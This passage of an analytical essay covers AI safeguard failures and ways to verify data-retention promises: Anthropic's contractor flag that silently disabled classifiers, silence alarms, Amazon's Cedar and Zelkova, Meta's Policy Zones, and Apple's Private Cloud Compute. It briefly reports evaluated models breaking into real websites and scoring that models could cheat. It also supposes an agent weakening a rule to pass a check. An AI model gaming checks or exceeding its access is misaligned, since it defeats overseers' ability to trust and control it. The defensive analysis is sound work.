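An unscreened request from a trusted user is therefore consistent with the promise. Most of the contractors hardly qualified as trusted, since outside vendors vetted them and Anthropic admits that many vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors". CB-1 appears to refer to the lower of the policy's two weapons thresholds, which concerns people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree.

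### One flag with two effects

The contractors worked on human feedback platforms, where people talk to a model or judge its answers, and the developer trains on the results. According to The Next Web, the vast majority could hold open-ended conversations. They generated about 133 million exchanges in total, an average of about 2,660 per person and roughly 400,000 a day.

Their traffic carried a flag meant only for Anthropic's internal use. A safe design would treat blocking and recording separately:

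block = flagged by the classifier, and the user is not exempt

record = flagged by the classifier

The internal-use flag stopped Anthropic's system from blocking dangerous requests or passing them to anyone for review. The log for contractor traffic was therefore empty, as it would have been if nobody had asked for anything dangerous.

A plausible reason to build a flag this way is that Anthropic's own testers send prohibited requests on purpose, and recording each one would leave reviewers with too many known tests to sort through. But the design is safe only while the flag is limited to traffic from a few trusted people. Knight Capital's router failed in a similar way when a flag reached a server where it still had an older meaning.

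Attempts to jailbreak the classifiers would not have exposed the gap either, because the outside researchers Anthropic pays to find jailbreaks attack a classifier that is running. The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Risk Report* that if someone claimed to have got around the classifiers, there would be a good chance that they had bypassed them entirely, without needing a jailbreak.

The gap closed in April 2026. That month, an outside tip led Anthropic to another failure involving its data-labelling vendors. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, the credential a program uses to call a model, and had used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could reach Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, with no blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it.

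### Why customers should care

Anthropic reported no effect on customers. The gap covered the feedback platforms, which customers do not use, and nobody reached customer data through the stolen key.

The case still bears on Anthropic's promises to customers, because the same mistake could affect customer traffic. If an engineer applied the internal-use flag to a university's account while investigating a fault and forgot to remove it, the university's researchers would get normal answers, perhaps slightly faster. Anthropic's reviewers would see no classifier flags, so neither side would have a reason to look for the mistake.

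A similar gap in a ZDR customer's traffic would also be harder to investigate afterwards. Anthropic could examine the contractors' conversations because it had kept them. For a ZDR customer, it normally keeps only the classifiers' results, so a flag that removed those would leave nothing to examine. Even the 30-day retention that Anthropic now requires for its strongest models would cover only about the last tenth of an eleven-month gap.

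### What the review could establish

After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that people had sent through the platforms and flag harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. The Next Web's figures break down as follows:

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | None reported |
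| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | All 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the transcripts they read, although a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use, meaning the information could serve legitimate or harmful ends. Anthropic concluded that the missing classifiers were very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

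The review is good evidence against open, large-scale misuse. If Sonnet 5 recognised only half of all misuse, and contractors had misused the models in ten unrelated conversations, the chance of it missing all ten would be 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. The review is much weaker evidence against misuse by one careful person, who might disguise every request in the same way and escape detection every time.

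Sonnet 5 also reviewed only the human side of each conversation. The original classifiers check the model's answers too, because a harmless-looking question can lead to a dangerous answer. Anthropic could have reduced this uncertainty by having Sonnet 5 review the answers too, and by mixing disguised test conversations in with the real ones to measure how many it detected.

The red-teaming transcripts are the weakest part of the evidence. Anthropic concedes that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. That person's requests would have been among the 378 red-teaming transcripts, where dangerous questions are expected. If all 30 transcripts in the sample were harmless, then at a 95% confidence level as many as 34 of the 378 could still have been misuse. Reading more transcripts would be of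 limited help, because a sincere request for help with a weapon may be worded exactly like an assigned test.

The conversations' short length is only modest reassurance. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), written by a security practitioner, Anthropic reasons that real help with a weapon takes repeated interaction over weeks. But a contractor could have had that through many short conversations. Contractors averaged 2,660 exchanges each, and a review that judges transcripts one at a time could miss a project spread across dozens of them. thezvi adds that a single exchange might matter a great deal to someone stuck on one step.

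Anthropic's conclusion is still probably right. Very few people want to make such weapons, and those who do face many obstacles besides a lack of information. The models' training to refuse presumably still protected most conversations, unless contractors were working with versions that had not yet had it. But this argument relies mainly on such people being rare, and the classifiers that were off exist for those rare cases.

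### A corrected rating

Anthropic published its first *Risk Report* in February 2026, while the gap was open. The report rated the risk from Anthropic's models helping with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as very low. In August, Anthropic corrected that rating to low and explained that the February assessment "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

Anthropic also raised its rating for misalignment, the risk that models act against their developers' intentions, from very low to low. That change had a different cause, the behaviour of models in cybersecurity tests, and it applied to the current assessment. The weapons rating is more awkward for anyone who relies on such documents, because the February figure was already wrong when Anthropic published it. Its analysts had assessed the classifiers' strength without knowing that a large amount of traffic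 bypassed them.

Anthropic wrote that the discovery points to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". That inference is sound, because nothing about the cause was specific to contractors and the gap had persisted through eleven months of ordinary work, including the preparation of a formal risk assessment.

Two other incidents support this. According to thezvi, models in one set of evaluations had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and broke into real websites in three cases. Anthropic noticed only when a disclosure by OpenAI prompted it to review its records. While investigating a recent model's odd behaviour, Anthropic also found that filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of its training data had been misconfigured for several generations of models.

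### Stopping to check everything

Anthropic had already tried a more thorough check on its training systems, in which models practise on automatically scored tasks called reinforcement learning environments. By spring 2026, its teams were producing environments faster than they could vet them. Some training runs had also accidentally exposed models' private reasoning to the scoring software. Anthropic tries to avoid this because it may teach a model to hide what it is thinking.

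Anthropic responded in April by freezing all changes to its production environments for about a month, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Engineers rebuilt the underlying software and wrote a specification that every environment had to meet. The teams that owned the environments tested and repaired them, and each repaired environment needed a new certificate before it could enter another training run. The company flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems including broken tasks, misconfiguration and scoring that a model could cheat.

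Customers never use these environments, but the method would suit exemptions from safeguards. A provider could freeze the creation of new exemptions, give every existing one an owner, and cancel any that nobody can justify within a month. Someone would then have to justify the contractors' flag, which a sampled audit would find only by chance.

Even with the freeze, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic is tightening the rules for dismissing a warning.

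### The same model on two surfaces

A dispute before the November 2026 US midterm elections shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell which safeguards are running. Dewey Square Group, working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, put voters' questions to seven chatbots. In October's data, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). One in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, including one that gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

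Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of a nonprofit's test used the company's developer interface (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, NPR). The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the web interface.

If the nonprofit is right, either the safeguards were also missing from the website or they do little to prevent this kind of error. To find out which, someone could ask both surfaces the same questions on the same day and record which safeguards ran on each answer. Only Anthropic can supply the safeguard records.

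Running a safeguard only in the app does not necessarily break a promise, and election safeguards are separate from the weapons classifiers. But a company that builds a voter-information service on the developer interface needs to know which safeguards are included. It may have liked Claude's answers on the website and then bought access to a version with fewer protections.

### Listing every surface

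The February report's blind spot suggests the first remedy, an inventory of surfaces. For each route to a model, the provider writes down who uses it, who vetted them, which models they can reach, and which safeguards must run. An extract for the weapons classifiers might look like this:

| Surface | Must the classifiers block? | Must the system record flags? |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' developer interface | Yes, except for vetted users | Yes |
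| Contractors' feedback platforms | Yes | Yes |
| Assigned red-teaming | No, within the assignment | Yes |
| Outside safety evaluators | No, within the agreed tests | Yes |

Some people need to be exempt from blocking, but nobody needs to be exempt from recording. Writing out the last column would have shown that a single flag should not control both.

Asking each team to list its surfaces is a poor way to compile the inventory, because people forget old tools and assume that someone else owns the shared ones. The model servers offer a better starting point, since every request has to reach one of them. Engineers can group a day's requests by the credential that sent them, match each group to a listed surface, and investigate whatever is left over:

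unlisted traffic = all requests answered − requests from listed surfaces

The contractors' 400,000 exchanges a day would have been hard to miss in such a count. If the remainder is above zero, the inventory is incomplete, and so is any risk assessment based on it.

Anthropic already publishes part of an inventory for its own employees' use of its models. ai.rud.is lists how much of each kind of internal traffic the company's monitoring software reads. The software reads all the reasoning that models produce in common agent tools, but only 0.2% of some other traffic and 0.02% of the remainder. All of the models' misbehaviour in cybersecurity tests occurred in the traffic with 0.2% coverage.

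A 0.2% sample can easily miss rare misbehaviour, since a problem that appears in a single request has a 1 in 500 chance of being sampled, but it is more than large enough to detect a missing classifier. On the contractors' platforms, it would have picked out about 800 exchanges a day, none with a classifier result. One person checking ten of them for a result would have found the gap on the first day.

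### Sending test prompts

The inventory records which safeguards should run, and a provider can find out whether they do by sending each surface a prompt that the classifiers ought to catch. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report*, a commentary on the blog yage.ai, recommends doing this regularly and treating the safeguard as broken as soon as one test gets through. The engineers should check for a record as well as a block:

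| | Flag recorded | No flag recorded |
|---|---|---|
| **Request blocked** | Working | Logging is broken |
| **Request answered** | Correct only for exempt users | The contractors' case |

The prompt has to come from an ordinary account on that surface, as do the planted strings that test a ZDR promise, because an answered request from an exempt staff account would look correct.

Engineers can test the classifier by teaching it to flag a harmless made-up phrase and then sending that phrase. This avoids using real requests for help with weapons, which are unpleasant to work with and could produce dangerous answers if the classifier is off. The test checks that text reaches the classifier and that the classifier's output has an effect, but not how well it recognises real danger. Anthropic still needs its red-teamers to test that.

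A harmless phrase would also help customers. If a provider published one, a hospital or ministry could send it every morning to confirm that the classifiers were running on its own account, without having to break a usage policy. Copilot customers can run a similar test with planted emails.

### An alarm for silence

The contractor gap called for an alarm that goes off when a classifier reports nothing, whereas safety teams usually set alarms for a rise in flagged requests.

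Anthropic's review gives a rough idea of how quickly such an alarm could have worked. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts over about 335 days, or 3.6 a day. If flags arrive independently at an average rate of λ a day, the chance of seeing none for t days is

e^(−λt).

With λ at 3.6, a day with no flags has a probability of about 3%, so an alarm that went off after one such day would give too many false alarms. A week with no flags has a probability of about 1 in 70 billion. Real flags come in bursts, because red-teaming exercises last for days at a time, and the original classifiers may flag more or less than Sonnet 5 does, so a cautious team might wait two weeks. The alarm would still have gone off by about June 2025, ten months before the gap closed.

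The alarm's expected flag rate has to come from the inventory, or from similar surfaces where the classifiers are known to work, and not from the surface's own history. The classifiers had been missing from the contractors' platforms since Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, so an alarm based on past traffic would have treated zero flags a day as normal. Comparing traffic before and after a release would have missed the problem for the same reason.

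On many surfaces, classifiers rarely flag anything. A customer that uses Claude only to summarise invoices may go years without a flag. The provider can instead compare the number of answers served with the number of classifier results, as long as it also counts harmless results. This comparison needs no customer text, so it works under ZDR, and a missing classifier produces a mismatch within minutes.

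The two counts need to come from separate systems. If the flag that disables a classifier also removes the traffic from the count of answers served, both totals fall and still match. The yage.ai commentary suggests that an independent service issue a receipt showing the active configuration before it lets any request through. Software could then look for receipts without a matching result.

In Anthropic's work with training environments, reviewers dismissed some correct warnings, and the same could happen here if a person has to act on the alarm. An alarm that goes off when a surface produces no flags is even easier to dismiss, because the obvious explanation is that nobody did anything wrong. It would be safer for the alarm to suspend the surface's exemptions automatically, and for engineers to restore them only after a test prompt has produced a flag.

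## Policy as code at Amazon and Meta

Test prompts and alarms can show that a safeguard has stopped working, but usually only after a faulty change has gone live. Policy as code can catch some faults before release. Engineers move a rule from the main program into a small formal language, and the program calls a separate policy engine for a decision whenever the rule applies. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Cedar* that rules buried in ordinary code are hard to write correctly, audit and change, because one new permission may require edits in several places.

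Software can check such rules with varying rigour. Open Policy Agent, a popular open-source engine, runs example tests before a release. Amazon's tools prove statements about every possible request. Meta's Policy Zones check data as it moves between systems and can block a transfer that breaks a rule.

### Testing with examples

To test rules in Open Policy Agent, an engineer writes a sample request and the decision the rules should give. In the examples in ManKier's *opa-test*, a copy of the test command's manual page, Bob may fetch his own user record, Alice may not fetch Bob's, and a request to list all users must fail. Open Policy Agent's *Policy Testing* describes such tests as a way to verify rules and to update them faster when requirements change.

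Suppose an AI provider stores every prompt unless the customer has ZDR. It then releases a "frontier" class of especially capable models and wants records of their use in case of misuse. An engineer changes the rule so that the system stores a prompt if the model is in the frontier class or the customer lacks ZDR. The provider has three tests:

- The system stores an ordinary customer's prompt to a standard model.
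- The system stores an ordinary customer's prompt to a frontier model.
- The system doesn't store a ZDR customer's prompt to a standard model.

All three pass, but the system now stores ZDR customers' prompts to frontier models.

Open Policy Agent can also report coverage, which is how much of the policy the tests ran. The three tests run both halves of the new rule, so a coverage report would show no gap. A fourth test would expose the fault, but the engineer who overlooked that combination when writing the rule may well overlook it when writing the tests.

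### Turning an access policy into a formula

Customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, write policies that control who may do what with their files and machines. AWS says its authorization engine, the software that applies these policies, handles over 1.2 billion requests a second. Nobody could list every possible request, so Amazon built Zelkova, an analyser that translates a policy into a logical formula that is true for exactly the requests the policy allows.

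Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, illustrate this with a university course. Policy X lets students read the exam, and lets teaching assistants read the exam and the answers. Policy Y lets everyone read everything in the course folder, except that students may not read the answers. If p is the person and r is the file, the formulas are roughly:

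X: (p = student and r = exam) or (p = assistant and (r = exam or r = answers))

Y: (r is in the course folder) and not (p = student and r = answers)

Students and assistants get the same decisions about the exam and the answers under both policies, so tests that pair each group with each file would find no difference. But policy Y also lets a stranger read the answers, because its ban applies only to students.

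Zelkova finds such differences by comparing formulas. A new policy N grants nothing beyond an old policy O if

for every request q, N(q) implies O(q).

Equivalently, no request q makes N(q) true and O(q) false. Zelkova uses a solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true, to search for such a request. If the solver proves that none exists, the result covers every possible request. Otherwise, it returns a counterexample, a specific request that the new policy allows and the old one refused.

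Amazon uses solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which can reason about text and numbers as well as true-or-false values. Wildcards in file names make policy questions very hard to answer in the worst case, but Backes and colleagues report that Zelkova answers 99% of questions about real policies in less than 160 milliseconds. If the solvers run out of time, Amazon's check for public access treats the storage as public. This errs on the side of safety but can lock out legitimate users.

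An AI provider also needs to run the check before release, because it can't undo a broken ZDR promise by correcting the rule afterwards. IAM Access Analyzer, a Zelkova-based service, looks for outside access after a customer has changed a policy. According to AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work*, the results can take up to 30 minutes to appear, and one type of policy waits for a periodic scan within 24 hours. A provider with ten million requests a day would handle about 208,000 of them in 30 minutes.

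### Finding the request that breaks ZDR

A solver would have found the fault in the frontier-model rule. Let z mean that the customer has ZDR, and let f mean that the model is in the frontier class.

Old rule: store = not z

New rule: store = f or not z

The commitment is that no request has both z and store. The engineer therefore asks the solver for a request that satisfies

z and (f or not z).

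If z is true, "not z" is false, so the formula can be true only if f is true. The solver returns the counterexample z = true, f = true. This could represent a case where a hospital with ZDR sends a patient's notes to a frontier model and the system stores them.

The engineer could simply go back to the old rule. But the provider wanted a record of every frontier request it answers, so the engineer should also ask for a frontier request that the system answers and doesn't store. The old rule gives the same hospital as a counterexample. No storage rule can satisfy both requirements while the system answers that request, so the engineer adds a rule about which requests to answer:

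store = not z

answer = not (z and f)

Now neither search finds a counterexample. The system refuses the hospital's request and explains why, and the hospital can set up a separate workspace without ZDR if it wants the frontier model. The solver can't determine whether customers should have to make that choice, because that is a commercial and contractual question.

Two yes-or-no values are easy to check by hand, but forty have about 1.1 trillion combinations. A solver can often rule out a fault without trying each one.

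Comparing the new rule with the old one would also have caught this fault, because the new rule stores more. But if the old rule was wrong, a new rule with the same mistake would pass, so the provider should also compare every version with a fixed statement of the commitment. For ZDR, the statement limits what the system may store. For a promise to run classifiers, it must set a minimum for what the system screens, so an engineer would use the solver to search for an answered request that no classifier had checked.

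### What Amazon has proved about Cedar

Amazon designed Cedar, a newer open-source policy language, so that solvers could analyse it precisely. Its rules either permit or forbid an action. A provider could write the ZDR promise as a forbid rule:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"storePrompt", resource)
when { resource.customer.hasZDR };
```

Amazon's engineers wrote a short model of Cedar in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, list the properties they proved about it, including these:

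- If any forbid rule matches a request, Cedar refuses it.
- If no permit rule matches, Cedar refuses the request.
- The order of the rules doesn't affect the decision.
- Looking only at the rules relevant to a request gives the same decision as looking at all of them.
- Every decision finishes.

Forbid rules override permit rules, so the ZDR rule above would have prevented any harm from the frontier-model mistake. The engineer's faulty permit rule would still have matched the hospital's request, but Cedar would have blocked the system from storing it. OpenAI's documented exception for images flagged as apparent child sexual abuse material would have to go into the forbid rule itself, since no permit rule could override that rule.

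Relying on a forbid rule alone is risky because Cedar ignores any rule that causes an error while it runs. If a customer's record had no "hasZDR" value, Cedar would skip the forbid rule, and a permit rule could then let the system store the prompt. Cedar's validator can detect a misspelled or optional field before release, but its guarantee holds only if live data has the expected format. Missing data is a realistic concern, since Google's outage began with blank fields in a policy record. The provider should also make the permit rule require a recorded "no" for ZDR. If the value is missing, the permit rule then fails too, and Cedar refuses storage by default.

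Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. In Cutler and colleagues' tests of three example applications, Cedar made decisions 43 to 81 times faster than Rego, the language of Open Policy Agent. The solver took 75.1 milliseconds on average to answer a query about the policies.

Amazon released its analysis tools for Cedar as open source in 2025. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* shows an engineer splitting one rule for a photo-sharing service into three simpler ones. The original rule let owners see their own photos and let other users see public ones. The tool found that the new rules, which looked equivalent, allowed less, because a rule forbidding access to private photos now applied to their owners. After the engineer corrected the rules, the tool proved that the old and new versions gave the same permissions. Amazon has proved that the translation from Cedar to formulas is correct, so any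 difference the tool reports is real, and a finding of no difference covers every request that fits the declared format.

### Proof still needs testing

The proofs apply to the Lean model, which has 1,673 lines. Customers run a separate program of 15,693 lines, written in Rust. Each day, Amazon runs millions of random policies and requests through both and checks that the answers match. Disselkoen and colleagues found four bugs while working on the proofs and 21 more through random testing. Ten of those 21 were found by comparing the Rust program with the model. Another eight were in the code that reads and formats policies, which has no Lean model.

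*Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) proposes a closer connection, in which software generates both the program that enforces the rules and a proof that the program is correct. This approach supports a narrower range of rules than Cedar. The paper concedes that neither approach eliminates the need for trust and that "both relocate it".

Amazon faced the same problem on a larger scale when it replaced the engine that authorizes all AWS requests. It spent four years building the new engine in Dafny, a language with built-in proof checking, and deployed it in 2024. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, by Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, describes how engineers studied the old engine to write a specification, a precise description of what the new one should do. They proved 52 statements about the specification that they expected to be true, and proved that the new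 engine matched the specification.

Amazon then ran the new engine on live traffic alongside the old one, which still made the actual decisions. The trial began with 0.1% of the samples and expanded to all of them. The comparison found rare cases in which the old engine behaved in ways that the specification didn't describe. This meant that the proofs, though valid, applied to a slightly different system from the one customers relied on. Amazon deployed eight versions in this trial mode, and the last one agreed with the old engine on 10^15 samples.

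By the rule of three, that many clean samples still allow a disagreement rate of up to 3 in 10^15. At a billion requests a second, that is about one every four days. The trial was still worth the effort, because the new engine was three times faster and Amazon can now prove that a later optimisation doesn't change any decision the specification describes, without another four-year project.

Policies can also combine in ways that analysing each one separately would miss. Suppose a company lets a partner company read its photos, and the partner passes that permission to one employee. The photo owner's policy doesn't mention the employee, so an analysis of that policy alone would conclude that the employee has no access. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that follows such delegations. The model answers 99% of questions within 349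 milliseconds, and an internal Amazon tool uses it to check proposed organisation-wide policies before they are applied. An AI provider would need something similar wherever a project can inherit or override its organisation's retention setting.

Barnett and colleagues compared their model with the real engine on about 1,500 cases, and the two always agreed. They also wrote a program that followed Amazon's public documentation and found two unusual cases that the documentation didn't capture. Amazon then changed the documentation. AI providers could usefully make the same comparison, especially those that give a warranty about their documentation, as OpenAI does.

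### Why a retention promise needs more than access rules

An access rule controls one step, such as whether a program may read a file, but a retention promise covers every place the text goes afterwards. Suppose a debugging tool may read prompts and write to a temporary folder, and a backup tool may read that folder and write to a permanent archive. An engineer could use a solver to prove that neither tool can copy prompts directly to the archive, since the debugging tool can't write to the archive and the backup tool can't read the original prompts. But the two tools together can still put a ZDR customer's prompt there.

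Zelkova checks which requests a policy allows, and each of these four permissions is allowed. It was not built to find such routes. *Checking Information Flow in Cloud-based IoT Access Control Policies (Extended Version)* (2026), which studies policies for internet-connected devices, found no earlier work that verified where information could flow under those policies.

Meta had a related problem keeping promises to use data only for certain purposes. It had relied on access lists and on conditions that engineers wrote into individual programs. People had to keep auditing these checks as the software changed, and the work grew too large when a requirement applied across dozens of systems. *Policy Zones* (Waye, 2025) describes Meta's solution, information-flow control, in which restrictions travel with the data.

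### How Meta's labels follow data

Policy Zones attaches a label to data where it enters Meta's systems. Anything made from that data must have restrictions at least as strict. Meta (2024) explains how this works inside a running program, using an invented rule that banana data may go into smoothies but not banana bread:

1. Engineers label the banana database. When a web request reads from it, Policy Zones records a violation, because the request has no label that would show its purpose.
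2. They label the request, and the label also covers the functions it calls.
3. Policy Zones now records two more violations, because the request writes banana data to two unlabelled logs. The engineers label one log and stop sending banana data to the other.
4. Once they have resolved every violation, they switch from logging to enforcement. Policy Zones then blocks any new write to a place without the label.

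The first stage lets engineers find existing flows without breaking the product. Enforcement protects the promise when someone later changes the code. If an AI provider labelled ZDR prompts this way, an engineer who added them to a new error log would see the code fail during testing or on the first live request. Without labels, the log would store customers' text without anyone noticing.

Data also moves between systems in bulk. In an example from Meta (2025), messaging data such as delivery times goes from an app into a queue, then into tables, and finally into reports and AI training. Engineers process most of this data with SQL, a language for working with tables. Software reads each SQL query to find its source and destination tables, and checks that the destination has the required label. If the check passes, the software issues a signed token that the storage system verifies before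 releasing the data.

A training job that reads labelled data takes on the label, and so does the model it produces. An AI company could use these labels to enforce a promise not to train on customers' content, since a training job with the wrong purpose could not read the labelled text.

Meta describes these labels as limits on purpose, but they could also include a deletion date. The rule would be

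delete-by(output) ≤ the earliest delete-by(input).

If an engineer combined a table due for deletion on 10 March with one due on 25 March, the new table would be due on 10 March. A label for ZDR data would forbid any lasting copy. The provider would still need deletion software that reliably acted on the dates, and a way to find copies that had lost their labels.

### What adoption cost

Policy Zones checks tens of millions of data flows a day across millions of datasets, and one flow may have to satisfy hundreds of requirements. Meta took years to reach this scale. A single complex requirement could involve hundreds or thousands of engineers, because the owners of each program and table had to label it and fix violations. The checks initially used too much computing power for Meta's busiest systems, and Meta redesigned them several times to make them ten times more efficient.

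Meta also had to simplify its rules. The first version could express intricate policies, but engineers struggled to work out why the software had blocked something, so Meta replaced these policies with plain labels and handled the exceptions separately.

Exceptions are necessary because labels can spread to data that doesn't need them. Suppose an AI provider counts how many requests it handles each day. The total comes partly from ZDR customers' requests, so a strict system would label it ZDR and prevent the provider from storing it, although it reveals nothing about anyone's text. In such cases, Meta lets engineers stop the label from spreading, which it calls reclassification. Each label has rules for reclassification, and a specialist sometimes has to review it.

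Each reclassification could also leak data. Anthropic keeps classifier results for ZDR customers, so it would need such an exception to store them. If an engineer later added a "reason" field that quoted the suspicious sentence, the same exception would let customers' text into storage. Anthropic could reduce this risk by limiting the exception to a fixed set of categories and scores, with no free text.

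Some of Meta's systems remain outside Policy Zones. Policy Zones cannot always follow data through programs written in general-purpose languages, so Meta keeps some of that data and processing separate. Meta also runs different versions of Policy Zones for program functions and bulk data, and requirements pass "eventually" from one to the other. That delay may be tolerable for a long-term limit on what data can be used for, but a zero-data-retention (ZDR) prompt could reach permanent storage before its label did.

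Even where Policy Zones works, it may not enforce a rule on every data flow. When a new label would break existing software, Meta's tools suspend enforcement for the affected flows and give engineers a list of them to fix. Until the engineers finish, a provider using this method could truthfully say it had deployed a rule while data still moved in ways the rule forbids, so it should count the suspended flows and report them to its auditors.

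An AI provider may have an easier job than Meta did, because a new company has fewer old tables and ZDR text should exist in relatively few places. The provider could start with the gateway, logs, error reports and training data. This is similar to what Meta recommends from its own experience, which is to get one use case fully working before building a general system.

### Turning a contract clause into a rule

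Before any of these tools can help, someone has to decide exactly what the promise means. An engineer turning OpenAI's ZDR promise into a rule, for example, would have to ask:

| Part of the promise | Question |
|---|---|
| Prompts and responses | Does this include file names, summaries and numerical representations of the text? |
| Retain | Does an encrypted cache that lasts 24 hours count? |
| After processing | When does processing end if the system retries a failed request an hour later? |
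| Customer | Does the setting apply to the whole organisation or to one project? |

OpenAI's documentation allows the cache, so a rule that banned every temporary copy would be stricter than the promise. The contract may not cover other questions. Lawyers and engineers then have to settle those together, and the provider should publish any answer that a customer would care about.

Researchers have tried using language models to translate written requirements into Cedar. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 200 cases. Policies that a model wrote directly matched the reference policies in 132 cases, and those produced with AutoCedar matched in 178.

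AutoCedar gets better results by breaking the requirements into small statements of what the policy must allow and what it must refuse. A person or another model approves these statements before AutoCedar writes the final policy. If it is unclear whether a list of permitted cases is complete, AutoCedar prompts the reviewer to clarify. It then checks each draft with a solver and returns any counterexample to the model that wrote the draft. That model can change the policy but not the approved statements.

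The tool can still prove the wrong thing if a reviewer approves a bad definition. Vatsa and colleagues give the example of a musician who lets "band members" download an album. If the software records that someone is in a band but not which band, members of any band can download it. No later check can find that mistake. An AI provider could make the same error by recording one ZDR setting per organisation when each project can choose its own. The solver would prove that the system respects the organisation's setting, even though a project with ZDR might have no protection.

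A translation that covers more of a policy can also be too strict. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) used a model to translate an 88-rule medical policy into Cedar, covering more of it than earlier researchers, who had coded only 23 of the rules by hand. On non-adversarial tasks, the new version blocked 85 of the 86 runs that tried to change a record, even though those runs had broken none of the 23 hand-coded rules. That could mean the agents were breaking many of the other rules, or that the translation was too strict for them to do useful work. The experiment measured coverage, not usefulness, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. Mondl and colleagues warn that developers may switch off protections that get in the way too often.

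Cedar has no memory of earlier requests. It can decide whether the system may store a prompt now, if the program supplies the relevant facts, but it can't establish by itself that another program deleted the prompt 30 days later. A provider needs separate evidence of the deletion, such as a search for text kept past its deletion date.

### What the proof leaves out

Even if a provider has translated the promise correctly and the solver finds no counterexample, the policy engine depends on the data it receives from the rest of the system. If a machine has fallen back to an out-of-date settings file, the engine will correctly apply the rule to the wrong value. The provider therefore has to test the path from the customer's dashboard to the engine, including how it handles delays and failures.

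A program, such as one that writes error reports, can also store text without checking with the engine. The provider could prevent this by letting only one service write to permanent storage and requiring that service to get a decision from the engine first. Meta's signed tokens work similarly.

Both kinds of check cover only the parts of the system that someone has described. AutoCedar does not check actions that the requirements omit, and Anthropic's risk analysts likewise missed the contractors' platforms because they had not listed them. A solver that checks "every possible request" covers only the requests in the model that engineers gave it. The proof also does not show customers that the provider is running the analysed software. Showing that requires attestation of the kind Apple uses for Private Cloud Compute.

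### When AI writes the changes

Demand for these checks is growing because AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI labs, and changes arrive faster than people can review them. Vatsa and colleagues cite a survey in which fewer than half of developers said they always verify AI-written code before it ships. They also argue that automated bug-finding helps less with permission errors than with memory errors. A memory error can crash the program, which testing software can detect. A program that shows one user another user's record keeps running normally, and this counts as a fault only because a written rule forbids it. The same is true of a program that stores a ZDR prompt.

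People can review a provider's rules closely because the rules are much shorter than the code, and software can then check each change against them. The Lean model of Cedar is about a ninth the size of the Rust program, and a provider's retention rules might fit on a few pages. When an AI agent rewrites the logging system, reviewers would still look for other problems, but they wouldn't have to read the code to work out how it treats every combination of customer and model.

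This arrangement fails if the agent can also edit the rules. An agent told to make a failing check pass might weaken the definition of ZDR, and the change would then pass the solver's check. The provider should therefore keep its commitments in separate files that the agent can read but not alter, and require both an engineer and someone responsible for customer contracts to approve any edit. Meta similarly limits who can create a label, attach it to a dataset or remove it.

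## Apple's Private Cloud Compute and what outsiders can check

A proof about a retention rule is of little use to customers unless they know that the provider's servers run the software the proof covers. Apple built its cloud AI service, Private Cloud Compute (PCC), so that a customer's device could check this. PCC handles requests from iPhones, iPads and Macs that are too demanding for the models on those devices. A device sends data to a PCC server only after checking that Apple has publicly listed the software the server is running.

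Apple announced the Private Cloud Compute design in 2024. The company's engineers warn in *Private Cloud Compute* that a new version of an ordinary AI service could start logging sensitive data without outside researchers being able to tell. Willison (2024) described the problem as ensuring that privacy "isn't broken by a future code change".

### How a device checks a server

Apple identifies each version of the server software, called a build, by its measurement, which is a hash of its code. The check then works as follows:

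1. Apple adds the build's measurement to a public log.
2. When a server starts, its security hardware loads only code that Apple has signed. Nobody can add other code while the server is running.
3. The server produces an attestation, a statement of its measurement signed with a key held in the hardware.
4. A user's device asks for a server, and Apple's load balancer offers a small group. The device checks each server's certificate and attestation, and looks for its measurement in the log.
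5. The device encrypts the request so that only servers that passed can read it. The load balancer and other machines along the way don't have the keys.

If m(s) is the measurement of server s and L is the log, the device sends data only if

the attestation of s is valid, and m(s) is in L.

The log has to be hard to rewrite. Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency Technical Details Page* explains the usual method, a Merkle tree, which Google uses for a similar log of phone software. Suppose a log contains four builds with hashes h1 to h4, and H is the function that computes a hash:

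a = H(h1, h2)

b = H(h3, h4)

root = H(a, b)

To prove that build 3 is in the log, the operator supplies h4 and a. Anyone who knows h3 can then compute b, combine it with a, and check that the result matches the root. A log with a million entries needs only about 20 hashes for this proof. If the operator altered an old entry, the root would change. A further proof shows whether a longer log still contains the earlier one intact. A dishonest operator could still keep two logs and show them to different people, so devices and researchers need some way to compare roots.

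### Following one update

Suppose an Apple engineer investigating crashes adds code that copies the user's prompt into an error report. In an ordinary cloud service, that code could reach every server the same afternoon without customers seeing any difference.

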